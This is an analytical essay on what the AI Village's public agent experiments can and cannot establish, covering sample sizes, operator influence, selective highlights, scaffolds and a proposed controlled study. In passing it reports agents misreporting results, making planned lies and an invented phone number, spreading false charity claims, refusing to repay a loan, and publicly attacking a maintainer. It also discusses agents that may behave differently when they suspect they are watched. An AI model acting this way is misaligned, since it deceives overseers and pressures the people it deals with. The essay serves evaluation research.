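| San Francisco event | Schiavo, for a week | Venue and supplies | Attendance, probably | No case recorded |
| Play-money loan | No case recorded | The loan, probably with interest | Mana for the repayment | The loan, unless Bayesian offered it |
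| Stockholm café | The lease and starting capital | Staff and suppliers | No case recorded | A permit from the police |
| Manchester meetup | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Speakers, sponsors and guests, some of whom the organisers may have known |
| Email to Shevlin | No case recorded | No case recorded | No case recorded | His attention |
| Proposal to matplotlib | No case recorded | No case recorded | No case recorded | Review by a volunteer |

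The categories overlap. Mona's suppliers were strangers before they were paid, and some Manifold users who sent mana may have watched the AI Village as well as traded on it.

People who were assigned or paid to help did nearly all the physical work. Schiavo hired a hall and Mona's baristas served coffee because it was their job, however clumsily the agents asked. Their work is therefore little evidence of whether an agent can persuade anyone, but it does show what an agent can do when it doesn't have to. The AI Village's agents planned a three-hour event in five days with Schiavo's help, and Mona kept a café open for weeks.

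These helpers could also correct the agents. Schiavo objected to the rule about QR codes before the posters went to the printer. The baristas had less influence because they usually discovered mistakes only when the delivery arrived, but they could explain to Mona why eggs shouldn't go in a high-speed oven. Schiavo and the baristas could also turn to operators if an agent didn't act on their corrections.

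The strangers these agents approached had to protect themselves. The police could return a bad drawing, and Shambaugh could close a proposal, though the agent that made it then attacked him publicly. Bayesian, who had lent mana to Opus 4.6 on Manifold, had the weakest position. The mana was gone by the time it became clear that the agent wouldn't repay it, and every message Bayesian sent strengthened the agent's belief that it was resisting coercion. Manifold users who followed the affair now have good reason to ask the next agent for collateral, or to lend only to its operator.

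## What an uncontrolled public experiment can establish

The Manifold users who ask the next agent for collateral will be generalising from a single loan. Their caution is sensible, but one loan is poor evidence of how agents usually treat lenders. Most conclusions people draw from the AI Village also generalise beyond the recorded case, and some need far more evidence than others.

### Six claims and the evidence they need

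"AI agents ask strangers for help" can mean that an agent once did so, that it came up with the idea on its own, that a certain model often does so, or something stronger. The table starts with the claim that needs the least evidence.

| Claim | What a public log supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can do this | One case, with the actions, messages and screenshots | Often, outside confirmation that the result is real |
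| It did so unprompted | Chat, memories and steering messages in which to look for an earlier mention | The exact prompts and the text the model learned from |
| This model tends to do so | Many days of one copy of the model | Independent runs |
| One model does so more than another | Several models with the same goal in the same weeks | Several copies of each model, kept apart |
| A given factor caused the result | The date of a change, and events before and after it | A run in which only that factor differed |
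| Strangers in general would respond | Some replies, gifts and complaints | A known sample of strangers who received the appeal, including those who ignored it |

One genuine case is enough to show that an agent can do something. But AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, the collection of transcripts the charity opened to researchers in June 2026, comes with a warning that agents misreport events, so users should check an agent's account against the screenshots. For example, Claude Opus 4 believed it had sold 40 items of merchandise when it had sold 24. Even a real result may not demonstrate the ability in question. According to Tekofsky, the only checkmates in the agents' chess tournament came from agents that let the chess program Stockfish choose their moves.

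Failures are weaker evidence than successes. o1 spent six days trying and failing to send a press release, but it might have succeeded with a different email program, and even many failed attempts don't rule out success on the next one.

A larger sample doesn't show whether an idea was unprompted. *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities* (2026) draws on a public collection of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from Moltbook, the social network for agents. The collection doesn't include the agents' prompts, so nobody can tell whether an agent wrote a post on its own initiative or because its owner told it to.

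*OpenLife* (2026) ran into a related problem. It sorted the chat messages of six long-running agents into reactions to humans, reactions to other agents, and spontaneous messages. The number of spontaneous messages rose steeply after the researchers made a change they call a "reframing", and the paper concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effect of this change from the agents' own development. Even when nobody has just written to an agent, its message can still result from something the operators did.

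### What one occurrence implies about frequency

A single run of an experiment can show that an agent asked a stranger for help, but it can't reliably show how often the agent would do so if the operators repeated the run many times.

If an agent asks for help in its only run, the exact 95 per cent interval for how often it asks goes from 2.5 per cent, or once in 40 runs, to 100 per cent. The interval leaves out every rate at which the observed result would be too surprising, with a limit of 2.5 per cent in each direction. The chance of seeing the behaviour in a single run equals its true rate, so the result rules out rates below 2.5 per cent. It does not rule out high rates, because a behaviour that always occurs would also occur in the one run.

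If a behaviour occurs in eight of ten independent runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is about 44 to 97 per cent. If the true rate were 44 per cent, only about one in 40 sets of ten runs would show the behaviour eight or more times. Ten runs can thus show that a behaviour is fairly common, but not whether it occurs about half the time or almost always.

Comparing two models takes many runs. Even if one model asked for help in eight of ten runs and another in three of ten, the difference could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives two models that behave alike a 7 per cent chance of differing by at least that much.

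The AI Village usually has one run per model. Tekofsky writes that Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly double the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finishing 15 chess matches to Sonnet's eight and making 18 exhibits for a digital museum to Sonnet's eight. Similar results on two goals are more convincing than a result on one, and we would expect the newer model to be faster. But both results come from the same copy of each model, so they can't show how much the pace varies between copies.

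The intervals also assume that someone decided what to look for before the run, but observers of the AI Village usually write about whatever strikes them. Suppose an oddity had a 1 per cent chance of occurring for each agent on each goal. With ten agents and the dataset's 45 or so goals, it would have about 450 chances to occur. If these were independent, the probability of it occurring at least once would be 99 per cent. Someone who read about that one case and applied the interval for a single run would conclude that the rate was at least 2.5 per cent, more than double the true figure.

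### Why twenty days are not twenty runs

Counting each day as a separate observation does not give a larger independent sample, because an agent in the AI Village starts each day by reading its own notes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded so many supposed bugs that it expected more of them, so each day's complaint helped to cause the next. If an agent complained about broken software on ten days out of ten, the exact interval would put the rate above 69 per cent, but that calculation assumes the days are independent.

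If *n* observations have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent observations. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 days of observation (four five-day weeks) would carry about as much information as 20 / 10.5, or 1.9, independent days. Nobody has published a value of *r* for the AI Village, and it presumably differs between behaviours. Even if *r* were zero, the 20 days would only show how this copy of the model behaves with this history, and a fresh copy might behave differently.

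Emails raise the same difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5's 60 emails to healthcare companies may all result from a single bad decision to guess the addresses, so counting each email as separate evidence about the model could overstate how often it made that decision.

### Influence between agents

Agents that can talk to each other don't count as independent runs. The four Claude models that made false claims about Heifer International shared a chat, so their emails are better evidence that such a claim spreads between agents than that each model would have made it up on its own.

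AI Digest has tried to test this kind of influence. When the agents competed to play the most computer games in a week, they announced which games they were winning, and other agents switched to those games and scored higher. Tekofsky reports that AI Digest repeated the goal without the shared messages, and the agents stuck with whichever game they had started on. This is much better evidence that the messages caused the switching than a comparison between two different goals would be. AI Digest has also given goals to single agents, which were typically about as effective as the whole group. Tekofsky doesn't publish the number of repetitions or the scores for either test, so it is hard to tell how consistent the results were.

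*Emergence World* (2026) comes closer to a controlled design. Its researchers compared models from different companies in parallel simulated worlds that started out the same, and they released the prompts and settings along with logs of representative runs. The sample size in such a study is the number of worlds, not the number of agents, because agents in the same world influence one another.

### Viewers and operators

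Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers to its Substack newsletter in one week of 2025. That would probably please an unknown writer, but Opus 4.5 already had an audience watching it work in the AI Village. The subscriber count doesn't show how many of the 98 came from that audience, so we can't use it to learn how strangers respond. The money from the two fundraisers has the same weakness, and too much else changed between the fundraisers for a comparison to isolate a cause.

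The operators influence the agents through standing instructions and automatic reminders as well as steering messages. Binksmith reproduces an instruction, given only to the Gemini agents, to always look up a button's position before clicking. According to Kozobarich, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept promising to make progress but once stopped 80 minutes early, and the AI Village eventually needed an automatic reminder for idle agents. These changes are reasonable, but if an agent became more persistent at about the time the reminder was added, it would be wrong to credit the model with the whole improvement.

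### Selective highlights and machine-written summaries

Binksmith acknowledges that AI Digest can report only a fraction of what the agents do. The team picks what readers will enjoy. AI Village's blog has posts titled "Saving Gemini" and "AIs finetune their own leader: A barking simpleton", and a post about routine work, such as an agent finishing a spreadsheet, would have attracted fewer readers. The stories can still be true, but because they were selected this way, they can't be used to estimate how often such things happen.

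The machine-written summaries cover each day and goal, so they seem to avoid the selection problem, but they are less reliable on appeals. According to AI Digest, the model that writes them can't see inside the agents' computer sessions, where the agents write and send their emails. A summary of an email campaign therefore relies on what the agents told each other about it, which probably helps to explain the low email counts in the summaries for autumn 2025.

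Claiming that something never happened is also risky when nobody has searched the whole record. Tekofsky initially reported no planned lies by the agents, but AI Digest later reviewed their reasoning and found some.

### Agents that suspect a simulation

By late 2025, the agents increasingly assumed that they were in training or in an evaluation. On New Year's Eve, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it was Day 274 "in this simulation". An agent that thinks it is emailing characters in a test has little reason to worry about annoying them, so its behaviour might be a bad guide to how it would treat people it believed to be real. But it may be more careful than usual if it expects an evaluator to read its emails.

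The agents' words don't prove what they believe. Gemini 3.1 Pro's warning about a "simulation" dramatised an ordinary note. During the chess tournament, Gemini 3 Pro wrote as if a human operating its computer had slowed down and needed coffee. It is unclear whether either idea affected what the agents did next.

An agent's suspicion that its situation isn't real matters more for some claims than for others. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues that it mainly threatens tests of whether a model behaves well, because a model may act differently when it thinks it is being watched. If an agent succeeds at a task, it has the ability, whatever it believed at the time. By this reasoning, the gathering in Dolores Park would still show that agents can find a host, even if every agent had thought the event was simulated. The unwanted thank-you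 emails are harder to interpret, because the question is whether an agent would also send them to people it believed were real.

### Would better software have prevented the failures?

Some people suspected that the agents looked clumsy mainly because AI Digest had given them a weak scaffold. One critic saw such errors far less often in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which the company had put much more effort into. Others answered that models are better at writing code than at finding buttons on a screen.

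AI Digest tested the objection by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a scaffold based on Claude Code. Binksmith writes that the operators noticed no major difference between the two copies over four months. He concludes that the usual scaffold probably doesn't hold the models back much compared with the best general-purpose scaffolds.

This is decent evidence against a large effect, because the operators would almost certainly have noticed if one copy had done far better than the other. But Binksmith reports an impression without scores, and the operators presumably knew which copy was which. Both copies also took part in the AI Village, so they could have picked up each other's ideas. The operators might easily have missed a moderate difference in how often or how honestly the copies wrote to strangers.

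The comparison also covers only one fairly recent model. o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much worse at using a mouse, so a scaffold that let them avoid it might have helped them far more. Binksmith accepts that a scaffold built for a single field would usually do better than a general one, as special tools have done for models that play Pokémon. Email is an obvious candidate for such a scaffold. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so AI Digest wrote a script that lets it use Gmail through typed commands, and Binksmith says it manages well with occasional help from other agents.

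With a script like that, o1 would probably have sent its press release on the first day. It is less clear that better software would have stopped Sonnet 4.5 from reading a refusal as an endorsement. But the scaffold also includes memory, and storing the charity's original reply next to the agents' interpretation might have limited the damage.

### The case for open-world evaluation

Kapoor and 17 co-authors, including Tekofsky, want more experiments of this general kind, which they call open-world evaluations. By their definition, an agent typically works on a long, messy task in a real setting. There are few tasks, humans may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers judge the result mainly by reading the log.

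One argument for uncontrolled public experiments is that benchmarks can overstate or understate what an agent can do. A task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough for a company to train on, so a high score may exaggerate what a model can do elsewhere. A capable agent may also fail a benchmark because of a CAPTCHA or a badly designed form. A researcher who watches a single run can remove such an obstacle and see how far the agent gets. One success under favourable conditions may be enough to warn institutions of an ability that could soon become common.

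For their own first experiment, the researchers asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the OpenClaw software to publish a simple app in Apple's App Store. The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple accepted it ten days later. The run cost roughly $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the agent spent almost all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Humans stepped in five times, but the researchers blamed the agent for only one of these, when it couldn't find login details they had already given it.

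The log also showed that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form required one, even though it had earlier asked the researchers for help with the login details and could have asked for their number. The result alone would not have revealed this. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for human input, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. Their scoring rule may have made the agent less likely to ask for help, which is a problem for anyone who wants to study appeals in this way.

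Kapoor and colleagues write that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ more than two models do. The internet also changes, so the same task is different a year later. They recommend that researchers state what ability they are measuring, rehearse, monitor the agents as they work, record every human intervention, publish the logs and report the cost.

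The AI Village follows some of this advice. It shows the operators' messages in the chat, gives a rough monthly cost, and has opened its logs to researchers. It is less clear about what it measures, because the amount raised for charity depends on persuasion, computer skills, audience size and luck. Human intervention is also easy to underestimate. Kapoor and colleagues' own survey lists the human role in the AI Village as "setup-only", although viewers coached the agents for months and the operators still send messages to steer them.

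### Publicity or science

Other people doubt that the project is worth its cost. When Kokotajlo guessed that the AI safety community should spend about $4 million a year on the AI Village, one critic answered that as science it was one more exploration among many, and that AI already had enough hype. Another feared that imitators would build tests that companies could easily use to make their models more capable. A more sympathetic reader worried instead that people who watch an agent get lost in Google Docs might conclude that agents are a dead end. Kokotajlo replied that he expected to learn about as much from the AI Village over the next few years as from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

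AI Digest wants publicity, as its critics say, but that doesn't necessarily make the evidence unreliable. Wanting a good story affects what AI Digest writes about, while its software records nearly everything.

Publicity probably does more harm to the choice of goals. Frequent new goals keep the project entertaining and reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Repeating one fundraiser twenty times would give a better estimate of how often a behaviour occurs, but few people would keep watching. Kokotajlo's comparison with METR is therefore fair for discovering new kinds of behaviour but too generous for measuring them.

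### The released transcripts

The released data let outsiders check much of what AI Digest has written. They include about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million steps of computer use, most with a screenshot. Researchers have to apply for access and agree not to train AI systems on the data without permission and not to identify anyone in them.

The memory entries are the most valuable part for finding out where a plan came from, because researchers can use them to trace it back to the day it first appeared. A separate file lists dated changes to the prompts and tools. The exact prompts are missing, although AI Digest says it may release them to vetted researchers. Until it does, an outsider can't fully rule out that a plan came from something in a prompt.

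The data are less useful for finding out who responded to the appeals. AI Digest left out the viewers' accounts, and the ban on identifying people stops a researcher from checking whether a donor was already a follower. The ban is right, since most recipients never agreed to appear in the data, but because of it researchers can't tell from the transcripts how many of the people who helped were strangers.

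The published analyses of the appeals still come mainly from AI Digest and a few close followers, such as floomf2653, who reconstructed the loan affair. AI Digest includes a small quantitative analysis with the data, a count of how often the agents have said "genuinely". Claude agents have said it 2.3 times as often as all the others combined. This is a total, not a rate, so it partly reflects how many Claude agents there are and how much they talk.

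At ten seconds per step, reading just the dataset's computer sessions would take about 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, so researchers will have to let language models do most of the searching. The results will then depend on what they ask the models to find. *Transect* (2026), a paper on evaluating agents over long tasks, treats the methods of analysis and the people who interpret the evidence as part of the evaluation. To avoid producing another set of highlights, researchers should write down the question and the search method before looking, and check a random sample of the results by hand.

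### A better experiment

A controlled study could start with one question, such as how often a given model asks a stranger for help when its goal doesn't require doing so. The goal might be to write an accurate guide to a city's food banks. An agent could do this from websites alone, but emailing each food bank would improve the guide. If the agent sent such an email, its goal would not explain the request the way a fundraising goal would.

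The researchers would run many copies of the model, each with an empty memory and no contact with the others. They would remove every mention of human helpers from the prompt, then, for a random half of the copies, add one sentence saying that people are often glad to answer questions. With about 40 copies in each half, they would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting an increase from 20 to 50 per cent in the share of copies that ask for help. If none of 30 copies asked for help, they could conclude that the rate was below about 12 per cent.

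Eighty week-long runs of a single agent would cost about $12,000, not counting staff. This is based on the AI Village, which costs about $10,000 a month for more than 15 agents, or around $150 per agent per week. The estimate is rough because models differ in price, but computing costs are probably not the main obstacle to repeated runs. *Transect* is more pessimistic about long evaluations in general, which can take so much time and computing that evaluators can repeat them only a few times.

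Fresh copies of a model can't show what happens after months of accumulated memory, but the memory is text, so researchers could copy it. They could take Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes from the day before its plea for help and start 20 copies with the full notes and 20 with the notes about supposed bugs deleted. If only the copies with the full notes wrote despairing messages, the memory would be the cause. Researchers can run this test only while the company still offers the model.

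People would then have to decide where each strategy came from. Two coders could read every transcript separately, without knowing which model or prompt had produced it. They would mark the first mention of each idea, assign it to one of the five origins, and report how often they disagreed. Complete blinding may be impossible, since a reader might recognise a Claude model by its style. Expert readers are also hard to find outside a project. In a later open-world study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the people who wrote the original papers reviewed what the agents produced, and one of these reviewers belonged to the core team.

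The recipients should agree to take part. Researchers could recruit several hundred people and tell them that over the next month they would receive emails from unknown senders, some of whom might be AI agents. Each person would get a small sum to keep or give away. Agents would send some of the emails and human fundraisers the rest, in random order, and the researchers would know who had received each appeal and who had ignored it.

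*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 1,152 consenting participants played games where they could cooperate with an agent or exploit it. The agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personalities, and only the fair ones got people to cooperate as often as they do with other humans. An experiment with one agent personality and an audience of fans would not have shown this.

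People who have signed up to receive emails will read them more carefully than ordinary strangers do, so the share who donate would be too high an estimate for strangers. A comparison between two kinds of email would be more reliable, because both would have the same attentive readers. To study the agents' behavior, researchers could have a second language model play the recipients. It can't show how humans would respond, and an agent might notice something unusual. But it could turn down every request in the same words, and the researchers could count how often an agent accepts the refusal, sends a reminder, or tells the next charity that the first one was impressed.
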